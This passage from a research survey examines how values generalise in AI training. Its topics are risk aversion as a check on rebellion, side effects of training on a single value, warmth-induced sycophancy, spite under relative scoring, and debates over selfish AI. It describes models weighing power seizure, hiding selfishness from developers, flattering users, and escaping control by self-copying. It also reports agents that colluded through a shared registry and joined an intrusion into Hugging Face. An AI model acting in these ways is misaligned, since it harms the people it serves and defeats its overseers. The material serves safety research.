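Some values matter most in situations that developers cannot safely stage. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AI systems to be *risk-averse in resources*, meaning that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. Such a system would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble pays $50 on average. If the system values x dollars at √x, for example, the sure payment is worth 6.3 to it and the gamble is worth 5.

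Making a system risk-averse is meant to limit the harm if it turns out to have bad goals. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of seizing a trillion dollars by rebelling and would get nothing if it failed. If it were risk-neutral, it would cooperate only for a sure payment of more than $100 billion. If it valued money by the square root of the amount, anything above $10 billion would be enough.

Developers can train a system on small gambles, but not on real opportunities to seize a trillion dollars, and its choices about small gambles don't determine how it will treat large ones. A system could value money by its square root up to $10,000 and value every further dollar equally. It would behave perfectly in training and then prefer an even chance of $100 billion to a certain $40 billion.

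In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-8B to choose cautiously when the stakes were low, then tested it on choices with astronomically high stakes, across a range of 98 orders of magnitude. The original model chose the safe option, "Cooperate", about 2% of the time. This rose to around 70% after supervised fine-tuning or a method called tie training, and to 52% after DPO. Steering the model's internal activity, without changing its parameters, gave 39%. The effects also appeared in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in Gemma and Llama models.

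It is encouraging that the value extends this far at all, but, as the researchers acknowledge, a safeguard that fails three times in ten is not reliable. They also fine-tuned a reward model, which ranked suitably risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives 99.6% of the time. Training a model to recognise the right kind of reasoning was evidently easier than training one to act on it consistently.

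The test also varies the size of the stakes more than the kind of situation. A model could do well by learning to pick the safe option whenever a question sets out a gamble, but fail to do the same during a long task where the options aren't labelled. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training a model towards a described character can also instil risk aversion that extends beyond the training situations, and that the amount of training text mattered far more than anything else the study varied. It leaves open whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for anyone to buy the system's cooperation.

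Results from small models may not apply to the strongest ones, which start out with different attitudes to risk. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Qwen3 8B stayed close to risk-neutral whether a gamble was worth $10 or $10 million on average. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of a gamble's average value for certainty at the lowest stakes and about 15% at the highest. GPT 5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at the lowest stakes and would give up about 8% at the highest. These three models became more cautious as the stakes rose, perhaps because they learned this human tendency from their training text. A developer who tested them only on small gambles would have underestimated their caution on large ones.

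## Which values change together, and whether this can be predicted

Beneficial-trait RL rewarded fifteen traits at once, so it cannot show which trait affected which outside result. Training on a single value gives a clearer answer. Liu and colleagues trained models on one value at a time, using values taken from Anthropic's constitution, and measured how far each of the others moved. They used four base models, Olmo 3 in two sizes and Qwen3 in two sizes, and trained each by supervised fine-tuning and by DPO. This produced eight grids, one for each model and training method, showing how training on each of 49 values affected all 66 tested values.

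### A score for side effects

Each cell of a grid holds a generalisation score, G(v₁, v₂), for the effect of training on value v₁ on adherence to value v₂. A second model rates from 0 to 1 how well the trained model's actions fit v₂ in every conflict that involves it. If the average rating is a before training and a′ afterwards, then

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if adherence rises or stays the same, and (a′ − a)/a if it falls.

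Suppose training a model to admit uncertainty raises its adherence to fairness from 0.40 to 0.55. Training closed 0.15 of the 0.60 gap to perfect adherence, so the score is 0.25. If adherence falls from 0.40 to 0.30 instead, the model loses a quarter of its original adherence, and the score is −0.25. A score of −1 means the model no longer adheres to fairness at all.

An older version of the score divided falls as well as rises by 1 − a, which exaggerated losses in values that a model already followed closely. A drop from 0.95 to 0.65 scored −6 under the old formula and about −0.32 under the new one.

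On average, training closed 26–42% of the gap for the value it targeted. The side effects on other values were smaller but still considerable. In the smaller Qwen3 model after DPO, the targeted value scored 0.33 on average, and the other values moved by an average of 0.18 in either direction. The worst side effect scored −0.79.

The side effects were also surprisingly consistent across base models trained with the same method, with rank correlations of 0.87–0.94 between their grids. Grids from different methods had correlations of only 0.58–0.69, even when both started from the same model. So the side effects of teaching a value seem to depend more on how developers train a model than on which model they start with. The two methods also used different data (public preference pairs for DPO and synthetic examples for fine-tuning), so either the data or the procedure could explain the difference.

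### Predicting the side effects before training

Comparing the values' written descriptions is the easiest way to try to predict side effects, but it is almost useless. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the generalisation score.

A likely reason is that a value's description identifies its subject but not always the behaviour that training on it would change. "Acknowledging uncertainty" and "avoiding unnecessary hedging" both concern how confident an answer should sound, but they call for opposite changes in behaviour. "Giving honest feedback on creative work" and "pointing out flaws that everyone else ignores" have few words in common, yet both require a model to give unwelcome opinions. When Liu and colleagues gave the same embedding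 model examples of responses for and against each value, its predictions improved substantially.

Looking inside the model worked better still. The researchers had each base model write responses that supported a value and responses that opposed it, and recorded the model's internal activity for both. The average difference,

u<sub>v</sub> = mean h(supporting responses) − mean h(opposing responses),

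is a direction that represents the value as the model applies it. The cosine between two such directions then serves as the prediction. The best methods based on internal activity reached a correlation of 0.45 with the actual side effects.

The cosine between two values is the same in either order, but side effects can depend on which value is trained. Training on honesty might increase fairness more than training on fairness increases honesty. Liu and colleagues estimated how well any symmetric measure could predict the side effects by correlating each grid of side effects with a symmetrical version of itself, which gave a correlation of 0.89. This limit is generous because the symmetrical version is partly made from the original grid. Even a grid of random numbers would correlate at about 0.7 with its symmetrical version.

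A correlation of 0.45 leaves about four-fifths of the variation in the ranks unexplained. Little of this can be noise, because the grid from one base model predicts the grid from another with a correlation of around 0.9 if the training method is the same. The grids evidently share a stable pattern that the internal directions don't predict. It might come from peculiarities of the training examples, which the models shared. But when the researchers computed the directions from the actual DPO pairs, the predictions improved only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant. Some values may also shift after almost any training, which a measure of similarity between two values would not capture well.

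The pattern was less stable in a smaller pilot. *may research note* describes training one model on nine prohibitions, such as not telling white lies and not using stereotypes. The grids of side effects correlated at about 0.8 when the training was repeated with different splits of the data, and at about 0.63 when a different model was trained. Internal directions predicted the side effects with a correlation of 0.32.

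Developers can also examine a dataset before training on it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran sets of wrong answers through a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that hadn't been trained on them, and measured how strongly each set activated the model's internal direction for dishonesty. Among datasets on the same subject, those with more absurd answers generally activated it more, with a median rank correlation of 0.80. But no single threshold separated the worse datasets from the milder ones across subjects, so the method can help a developer choose between two datasets about cooking but can't show that either is safe.

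Predictions of this kind could also help developers decide which values to combine. Liu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3 model on 64 alignment targets of six values each. They then inserted a reply that violated the target into a conversation, had the user say "Tell me more", and checked whether the model returned to its values. Models held to their values better when the six values had similar internal directions (a correlation of 0.43), but similarity between the values' descriptions made no significant difference. The test measures how firmly a model holds its values, not whether they are good, since a set of bad values could be just as coherent.

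### Care, fairness and loyalty

The constitution values include being honest and considerate towards third parties even while serving the user, but none concerns loyalty. A larger set of 266 values that Claude had expressed in conversations with users gives more useful evidence about whose interests a model takes into account. Liu and colleagues sorted these values into four groups by their internal directions. Values that support users' relationships and emotional growth fell into one group, and values that protect third parties and society's long-term welfare fell into another. If that division holds, training a model to be kind to its users may do little to make it consider other people's interests.

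The boundaries between the groups are uncertain. When the researchers repeated the sorting with a different model, the two groupings had an agreement score of only 0.24, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means the groupings are identical. The groupings still matched the side effects of training better than two earlier classifications based on written descriptions.

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 15 values, including empathy, fairness and justice, one value at a time. They took existing preference pairs in which only one reply expressed the value and rewarded that reply. They then had the models write about political issues and counted the values expressed in the text. The base models trained on fairness most often expressed justice, equality, respect and empathy, besides fairness. Those trained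 on empathy expressed understanding, support, respect and inclusivity.

These accompanying values are unsurprising, and they are weaker evidence than Liu's grids. Empathy and understanding were common in the models' writing whatever the training, and appeared even after training on violence. The models were also instructed to express the target value, and in those that had already had post-training, this instruction accounted for most of the increase in its expression. For example, a Mistral chat model expressed the target value in 2.8% of its texts originally, 4.5% after training alone and 48.8% with both training and the instruction. A model that writes about fairness might still not act fairly when doing so requires a sacrifice.

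Neither study trained a model on loyalty, but two others suggest which values might change with it. Moral foundations theory, a framework from psychology, groups care with fairness as concerns about individuals, and loyalty with authority and sanctity as concerns that hold a group together. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how 14 models represent these concerns internally. Loyalty and authority were represented almost identically in all 14, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) used a survey instead and found that models that scored high on loyalty also tended to score high on authority and sanctity. Care and fairness scores were not as strongly related.

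Training a model to be loyal might therefore make it more deferential to authority, and training it to be caring might leave its fairness largely unchanged. These are guesses, since internal similarity predicts side effects moderately well at best. They would be easy to test with Liu's method, and the results would matter to a developer who wants a model that is loyal to its users but fair to everyone else.

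### Economics answers that change views on crime

Values can also change together when most of them are absent from the training data. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. One version learned right-leaning answers, such as that taxes on capital discourage investment. Another learned left-leaning answers, such as that these taxes are essential because wealth is so concentrated. All the answers were dry, academic and factually defensible, and none mentioned a party or a politician. The first model then gave more right-wing answers about criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, and the second gave more left-wing ones. Graham and colleagues call this *ideological generalisation*.

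Another model rates the political lean of each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The shift on a topic is the average rating after fine-tuning minus the average before. Two measures are based on this shift. *Breadth* is the range of topics absent from the training data on which the shift differs significantly from zero. *Amplification* is how much larger the shift is than the one produced by putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt. Suppose answers about prisons average 0.60 originally, 0.40 after fine-tuning and 0.55 after prompting. Fine-tuning has shifted them by −0.20 and prompting by −0.05, so the amplification is 0.15.

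The effect extended to holiday plans and food choices, while answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. It also appeared with data that a company might plausibly use.

| Training data | Average shift on other topics |
|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | −0.186 |
| Left-leaning economics | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | −0.135 |
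| Left-leaning business and finance advice | +0.131 |
| Workplace advice that looks for systemic causes | +0.152 |

On new economics questions, prompting produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On other topics it produced much less, especially for the right-leaning answers. A developer can therefore put a few examples in a prompt to preview, with little compute, which way fine-tuning will shift a model, but this can miss the most harmful changes. When Graham and colleagues put examples of insecure code in a prompt, the model did not become broadly misaligned, although fine-tuning on such code is the standard way to produce emergent misalignment.

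Part of the change was a loss of restraint rather than a move along the political spectrum. The right-leaning economics model's extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on questions designed to draw out far-right views, and from 0.11 to 0.31 on questions designed to draw out far-left views.

The models also seem to have learned particular characters more than whole ideologies. A version trained to answer like a snobbish lover of classical music became more conservative about transgender people but more left-wing about the environment. Some of the shift may come from word association, since the left-trained models chose to turn left at a fork in the road more often than the original did. Graham and colleagues have not established the mechanism.

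The left-leaning model shifted about half as much when the economics answers were mixed with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, but its shift was still significant on all ten main topics. The right-leaning model's shift remained significant on only two. The effect was also smaller in Gemma 3, an open Google model, with average shifts of −0.04 and +0.09. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a much smaller model to match the spread of Americans' survey answers. The match carried over better to new topics that were closely related to the training topic, as trust in institutions is to politics.

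### Warmth and false beliefs

The tone of training data alone can change what a model says. Graham and colleagues rewrote accurate food safety advice in the style of a wellness magazine, keeping it correct, and trained GPT-4.1 on it. When users described dangerous delusions, the model's score for challenging the delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, studied warmth, a tone that many developers want. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer and more empathetic without changing their content, then fine-tuned five models on the result. The share of wrong answers to questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points.

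The gap between the warm models and the originals widened to 11 points when the user also stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. Endorsing a user's opinion because the user holds it is known as *sycophancy*. The gap also widened when users said they were sad, though they were some of the people that training for warmth was meant to comfort. It was 11.9 points for these users, compared with 7.4 on questions without any personal remarks.

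Fine-tuning in general doesn't explain the result. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models refused harmful requests at about the same rate as before, and all but the smallest did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A developer who ran only these checks would have missed the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

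Arora and colleagues found that training on each of their 15 values, including justice and privacy, had the side effect of making the models' language more empathetic and validating. Whether a value is considered good is evidently a poor guide to its other side effects. Training on empathy or honesty made the models refuse more harmful requests, but training on creativity made them refuse fewer, even compared with training on deception or violence.

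Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons why warmer models make more errors. People often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings, so warmth and inaccuracy occur together in the text models learn from. Human raters may also have rewarded warm answers over correct ones in earlier training. In either case, the association comes from the data, and training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists, might weaken it. Nobody has yet shown that this preserves both warmth and accuracy.

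The experiment trained a way of speaking, which is different from giving weight to a user's welfare. Suppose a man has put his savings into a failing restaurant. A model that cared about his welfare would have a reason to tell him the restaurant was failing, but one that had only learned to sound caring might assure him that his plan was sound. He might well rate the second model as kinder.

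## Whether the evolutionary causes of altruism have counterparts in AI training

A model can learn to sound caring without giving any weight to anyone's welfare. Many animals do help others even when this reduces their own chances of surviving or reproducing, and biologists have found several mechanisms by which selection could favour a disposition to do so. Each mechanism favours helping a different set of beneficiaries. Reinforcement learning also selects dispositions, so if it has counterparts of these mechanisms, they should give some idea of whose interests a trained model will take into account.

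### Kin, partners and groups

Biologists call an act altruistic if it raises another animal's expected number of offspring and lowers the actor's own. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton worked out when a gene for such acts can spread. His rule is

rB > C,

where B is the benefit to the recipient, C is the cost to the helper, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the recipient carries the same gene by common descent. Suppose an act of help costs one offspring and gives the recipient three more. A full sibling has a relatedness of 0.5, so the gene gains 1.5 copies for each one it loses, and it spreads. A first cousin has a relatedness of 0.125. The gene then gains only 0.375 copies, so a gene for helping cousins on these terms dies out. It could spread only if the help were worth more than eight times its cost.

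This mechanism, *kin selection*, produces concern that is narrow and graded. Animals can't read each other's genes, so they rely on cues such as who is sitting in the nest. Their concern follows these cues even when the other animal is unrelated. A reed warbler, for example, will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest.

*Direct reciprocity* does not require kinship. Suppose two animals meet again with probability w after each encounter, and each stops helping a partner that has failed to help. Helping then brings a net benefit if wB > C. With the same B and C, the chance of meeting again must be more than one in three. In *indirect reciprocity*, the return comes from third parties who have learned of the help, and the probability that they know about it replaces w. Reciprocity can extend concern to strangers, but it gives no reason to help someone who cannot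 return the help when nobody is watching.

*Group selection* favours helpers when groups containing many of them outgrow groups containing few. Take two groups of 100 animals, one with 90 helpers and the other with 10. Without any helping, each animal would have two offspring. Each helper gives up one offspring to provide three more, shared equally across its whole group. In the first group, helpers end up with 3.7 offspring and the others with 4.7. In the second, the figures are 1.3 and 2.3. The helpers' share falls within both groups but rises from 50% to almost 58% of the whole population, because the first group produces 380 offspring and the second only 220.

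Hamilton's rule expresses the same arithmetic. The average helper lives in a group that is 82% helpers, and the average non-helper in one that is 18% helpers. The difference, 0.64, acts as the relatedness, and 0.64 × 3 is greater than 1, so helping spreads. If the groups were random mixtures, the difference would be close to zero and helping would decline. Group selection therefore depends on helpers mostly benefiting other helpers. It also favours traits that help one group beat another, so generosity within a group can develop alongside hostility towards outsiders.

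### Credit in place of relatedness

Copies of a language model share all their parameters, which seems to make them more closely related than any siblings. If their relatedness were 1, Hamilton's rule would predict that they help each other whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't work this way, because it reinforces a copy's helpful action only if that action is credited with the reward that results.

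Suppose two copies of the refund model work side by side, each handling its own complaints and receiving its own score. One copy looks up a purchase record for the other, which lowers its own score by 1 and raises the other's by 3. The training update then makes the helper's output less probable and the recipient's more probable. The recipient didn't help anyone, so its high score reinforces other behaviour, perhaps including asking for help. Training can therefore make the copies less helpful to each other, even though this lowers their combined score. In animals, by contrast, helping a sibling can spread the gene for helping, because the sibling's extra offspring can carry it.

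Training credits some share of the benefit to the helper's action, and this share, λ, takes the place of relatedness. In the simplest case, training favours helping when λB > C, where B is the benefit and C is what the helper gives up. The developer sets λ by choosing what the score counts.

| What each copy's score counts | λ | Effect on the helper's score of giving 3 at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
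| Its own result | 0 | −1 |
| Its own result plus a fifth of its partner's | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Its own result plus its partner's | 1 | +2 |
| Its own result minus its rival's | −1 | −4 |

A shared team score is the counterpart of group selection. It can work better because every member receives the same score, so a copy that helps is no longer at a disadvantage to its teammates. Idle members receive that score too, which makes learning noisier but doesn't systematically favour idleness.

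Repeated play is the counterpart of reciprocity, provided that the favour is returned within the same episode. The returned favour then counts towards the helper's total reward, discounted for delay. Suppose that helping loses the helper 1 point and the partner gives back 3 points ten steps later. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 per step, those 3 points are worth 1.05 at the time of the favour, just enough to make helping worthwhile. If they arrive one step later, they are worth 0.94, and the helper does better not to help. A favour returned in another episode doesn't count towards the total, so training on separate short tasks does not reward reciprocity.

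Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning (RL) can discover reciprocity under the right conditions. The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes work in which agents trained together found a new strategy called "memory-two bilateral reciprocity". Simulations and mathematical analysis confirmed that it performed well.

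The rule λB > C does not predict altruism towards people whose gains and losses are left out of the score. Refund agents with a shared score should learn to help each other, but they have no reason to avoid harming the supplier, for whom λ is zero. The rule also predicts only how agents behave, not their motives.

The rule does not apply to imitation, because a model learning to predict a story in which a nurse gives away her lunch is not penalised for her generosity. Pretraining can therefore teach a model to portray generous characters that no post-training score would have favoured, although RL may later erode their generosity if it lowers the model's reward.

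### How relative scores can favour spite

The last row of the table describes the opposite of kin selection. If a copy's score is its own result minus a rival's, helping the rival lowers that score in two ways, by reducing the copy's own result and by raising the rival's. Harming the rival raises the score whenever the rival's result falls by more than the copy's own. Macé and colleagues therefore recommend selecting agents on absolute performance wherever candidate models interact.

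Much RL on language models already scores each attempt relative to its group's average. This is normally harmless because the attempts run separately and can't affect each other. If they shared an environment, the pressure towards sabotage would depend on the size of the group. With 16 attempts, sabotage that lowers an attempt's own score by one point raises its relative score only if it lowers the others' scores by more than 15 points in total. With two attempts, it only has to lower the other's score by more than one point.

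Macé and colleagues describe other routes to spite that don't require a relative score. A reputation for accepting losses to hurt an opponent can make the opponent give way, as in the game of Chicken, where each driver wants the other to swerve. Training on many such games could favour an agent that actually wants to hurt its opponents, because its threats are then believable. A model could also copy spite from people who retaliate when they gain nothing.

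Human vengefulness suggests how a disposition might persist in situations where it doesn't serve its original purpose. It probably evolved as a deterrent, but Macé and colleagues cite a review which found that people don't seem to consider deterrence when they decide how to take revenge, and sometimes do so in ways that deter nobody. They also mention a hypothesis that hostility to out-groups evolved through zero-sum competition between groups. A training environment with teams, scarce resources and scores based on how each team ranks might produce similar hostility in AI systems. Such an environment could combine λ = 1 inside the team with λ = −1 outside it.

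These arguments are theoretical, and it is unclear how often real training creates the conditions they assume. The proposed remedies would take fairly little effort. Developers could add some reward for benefiting other agents, replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and search for situations that provoke spite and penalise it. They would have to preserve agents' ability to punish, because an agent that never retaliates is easy to exploit.

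### Selfishness learned from a generous opponent

Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, tested whether learning a selfish strategy in one game affects choices elsewhere. They used RL to maximise a language model's payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and the model learned to defect. They then tested it on the Dictator Game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division; on Social Value Orientation, which measures how someone trades their own gains against another person's; and on a questionnaire about narcissism and rivalry. The trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than the original.

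Whether defection is the better strategy depends on how the opponent responds to it. Suppose a player earns 5 points for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Over ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, constant defection earns 50 points and constant cooperation earns 30. Against an opponent that cooperates first and then copies the player's previous move, constant defection earns only 14, while constant cooperation still earns 30. Training against a reliably generous partner removes the future penalty that makes reciprocity worthwhile. Many training environments are similar, because simulated users rarely retaliate.

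The result resembles what happens after training on insecure code, except that defecting in a game isn't immoral, and a sensible player might do it without being selfish elsewhere. The selfishness carried over to other tests, which suggests the model learned something broader than a tactic. But the Dictator Game and Social Value Orientation also involve choices about payoffs, so part of the effect may be a habit of picking the larger number for oneself. Repeating the training against an opponent that retaliates would help to distinguish this habit from broader selfishness. If that model became more generous in the Dictator Game, where nobody can retaliate, then training on reciprocity would have led it to help even when the recipient can't reciprocate.

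### Generosity learned by watching people

An agent can also pick up concern for others without being rewarded for it. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a cooking game. Each player had 60 seconds to make as many onion soups as possible. The player on the left of the kitchen stood near the onions, while the one on the right had a long walk to reach them and kept calling for help. The player on the left could pass an onion across a bridge, but this took time they could have spent making another soup. The players didn't know that their partner was a computer program.

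In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White players 0.14. This difference was statistically significant only in that round, and individuals differed far more than the averages did, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21. Players whom the program helped in the second round shared significantly more in the third, while those it had ignored shared about as much as before.

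The researchers then trained one agent on each group's games by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers from behaviour a reward function that would explain it. Both reward functions placed a high value on onions in the player's own pot, but the agent trained on Latino players valued the other cook having an onion more than the other agent did. In the notation G + Σwᵢuᵢ, its estimated weight w for the partner was larger. The difference persisted in six new kitchen layouts without further training.

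Oliveira and colleagues also tried the reward functions in a different problem, where an agent with a good income can keep its money or donate one unit at a time to a poorer one. The agent trained on Latino players again donated more. But the researchers had translated "the other agent has an onion" into "the other agent has the resource" by hand, so the experiment did not test the hardest question about generalisation, which is what the learned value refers to in a new situation.

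The experiment shows that an agent can learn a level of generosity from the people it observes, without any selection for generosity. It provides little evidence about whom the agent would be generous to, because there was only one possible recipient and the experiment didn't vary who that was. An agent can learn bias from observation as easily as it learns generosity. If the players had shared only with members of their own group, the same method would have assigned a weight to members and none to outsiders.

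### When conduct insures a whole family of copies

In the examples so far, training credits each action separately. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) considers many copies of an agent that have linked outcomes. In each generation, every copy either completes its task or follows a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task. The environment then rewards one of the two actions, the same one for all copies. Copies that took the rewarded action produce m copies each, and the rest produce none.

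Suppose the environment rewards the task 80% of the time and conduct 20% of the time. A single copy does best by always completing the task. If every copy does so, however, the whole family dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. If a share f of the copies completes the task, and the environment rewards the task with probability p, the family's long-run growth rate is

log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

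The family's long-run growth rate is highest when f equals p, so 80% of the copies should complete the task and 20% should observe the rule. A copy in this mixed family earns a reward only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but with m = 2 the family grows by about 21% per generation, while a family in which 99% of copies complete the task shrinks by about 21%.

A copy that follows the rule accepts a 20% chance of being copied when it could have had 80%, and its family benefits. This resembles kin selection among identical relatives, but the benefit depends on the copies sharing a risk. If each copy were judged independently, always completing the task would be best for the family too. If all copies faced a common judgement in half of the generations, the family would do best with 88% of copies completing the task. Ordinary RL rewards the average score, so in this example it would push the AI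 towards always completing the task. The evolutionary model applies better to decisions about whole products, as when a company withdraws every copy of an agent because of what some of them did.

In a test environment that rewards only completed tasks, selection removes copies that follow a rule that hinders completion, whatever objectives their designers gave them. Brennan and colleagues relate this to an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. About 1,200 agents, each with its own cybersecurity task, turned a shared package registry into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investigation also found refusals, restraint and some help that didn't benefit the helpers. The incident doesn't show how the agents learned to behave this way, but task scores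 alone don't easily explain the unrewarded help. The agents may have picked it up by imitating people, for example.

Brennan and colleagues also study agents that learn how often each action earns a reward, a process they call *socialisation* when humans supply the rewards. More experience makes this learning harder to undo. As a simplified illustration, suppose an agent has seen 100 cases, 90 of which rewarded good conduct, and it violates that conduct to complete the task in 10% of new cases. After 20 further cases that reward only the task, its violation rate would already rise to 25%, and after 80 it would reach 50%. An agent that had seen 1,000 cases in the same proportions would need 800 further cases to reach 50%. Experience gives less protection to agents that forget old cases. Brennan and colleagues' experiments with small neural networks suggest that memory and the training target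 both matter, but they don't establish that language models work the same way.

### Whether natural selection will make AI systems selfish

Competition between AI products is another form of selection, and it operates on whole systems rather than on the outputs of one model. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that it would favour AI systems over humans. His argument has four premises:

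- AI development meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Systems vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread more than others.
- Competition will weaken human control over which traits spread. Companies and states that hand decisions to effective systems with few moral constraints will beat those that hold back.
- Natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own traits at others' expense. The agent need not intend this.
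- The mechanisms that produce altruism in nature will not protect people. Far more capable systems will gain little from human favours, they will resemble each other more than they resemble us, and groups made up only of AI systems will outcompete mixed ones.

He concluded that the most influential AI systems would probably be selfish.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but reply that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have produced many meek, obedient dogs by stopping aggressive animals from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich argue that the tendency towards selfishness comes from *blind* selection, in which no one chooses the criteria. People decide which AI systems to develop, release and copy, so GPT-5 did not come about because GPT-4 outcompeted its rivals in the wild.

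They add that commercial competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has more uses and more ways to fail, and its inner workings are opaque. Early breeders managed to domesticate animals without knowing about genes, though they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident. Domestication also doesn't guarantee safety, since some people breed dogs to fight.

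The breeding analogy is persuasive for traits that breeders can see. A breeder who removes every dog that bites in front of him may end up with dogs that bite only when he is away. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, and that a Darwinian explanation would need deception to build up over many generations without developers correcting it. But selection needs only a little initial variation, and an RL run provides thousands of rounds of selection between one release and the next. Redwood Research describes this kind of selection when it warns about training away only the reward-seekers that developers catch. It can happen without competition in the wild if the developers' tests are imperfect.

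The debate resumed in 2026. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. They argue that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge from current trends. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, recounts their objection that breeders chose traits that don't affect control, such as the taste of milk, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which does. They also point out that anyone can copy and modify a model with published weights, and that users may select for engagement or for evading filters.

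Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. He points out that countless farmers produced the crops of the Middle Ages without a central plan, and argues that varied preferences make it less likely that every lineage will become selfish. He also observes that chess programs became far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. That comparison is weak, because skill at chess doesn't include the ability to understand or persuade the people who run the program. His point about many breeders is stronger, but it only concerns who does the selecting. People can also select for harmful traits, as when a fraudster breeds a system to exploit pensioners.

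Both sides agree that AI systems which copied themselves without human control would be dangerous. Boudry thinks this will probably happen at some point and that such systems would be hard to eradicate. Every imperfect attempt would favour the ones that escaped it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long contest like the one with computer viruses, not a catastrophe. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) invokes the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious harm. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues for measurable thresholds for when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls, which would let regulators check part of what is in dispute.

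Hendrycks's argument also depends on the biological meaning of selfishness, which differs from the ordinary one. A mother who loves her child for the child's own sake is altruistic in the ordinary sense, but biologically her care is selfish because it spreads her genes. Likewise, if people keep AI systems that care about them and discard those that don't, caring about people spreads the systems' own traits. Selection then favours systems that are biologically selfish but kind in the ordinary sense. A system that only pretended to care could do as well, or better when no one was checking, so the argument again depends on how well people can tell real care from pretence.

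Group selection may also be stronger among AI systems than among animals. Helpers do well if they can find each other and exclude freeloaders, which AI systems might be able to do by inspecting each other's code. They could also create successors without the random mutations that introduce freeloaders into a group of animals. This would make cooperation among AI systems more stable, but it would protect people only if the systems included them in the group.

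A further objection is that evolved dispositions often extend beyond the situations that led selection to favour them. People rescue injured birds that will never return the favour, and some campaign against factory farming. No mechanism needs to favour these acts directly, because they can be by-products of sympathy that evolved among relatives and partners. The fourth premise concerns whether kindness to humans would benefit an AI system, but a by-product can persist without benefiting anyone who has it, as long as it does too little harm for selection to remove it. A model trained with a shared team score might come to care about anyone it works with, or only about other copies of itself. If its teammates in training were all copies, both dispositions would earn the same score.

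## In-group preference in language models

In experiments, language models often treat one group better than another, but it isn't always clear which group counts as their own. A model that plays a nurse on a hospital's website might side with other nurses, with models from its own developer, or with AI systems against humans. It would probably stop favouring nurses when the developer changed the character, but favouring AI systems could affect everyone who uses the model.

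### The minimal-group experiment

Around 1970 the psychologist Henri Tajfel divided participants into meaningless groups and asked them to share out rewards between other people, knowing only which group each person belonged to. Participants tended to favour members of their own group, although they had no history with them and nothing to gain.

To run this "minimal-group" experiment on a language model, researchers assign the model to a group in its prompt. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) closely followed Tajfel's design. They created 64 agents in two groups and had each agent divide points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. The middle columns gave the two recipients about the same number of points, and each step to either side gave one more and the other less. When the recipients came from different groups, the agents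 favoured their own group in all three versions of the table, which differed in how much one recipient lost for each point the other gained.

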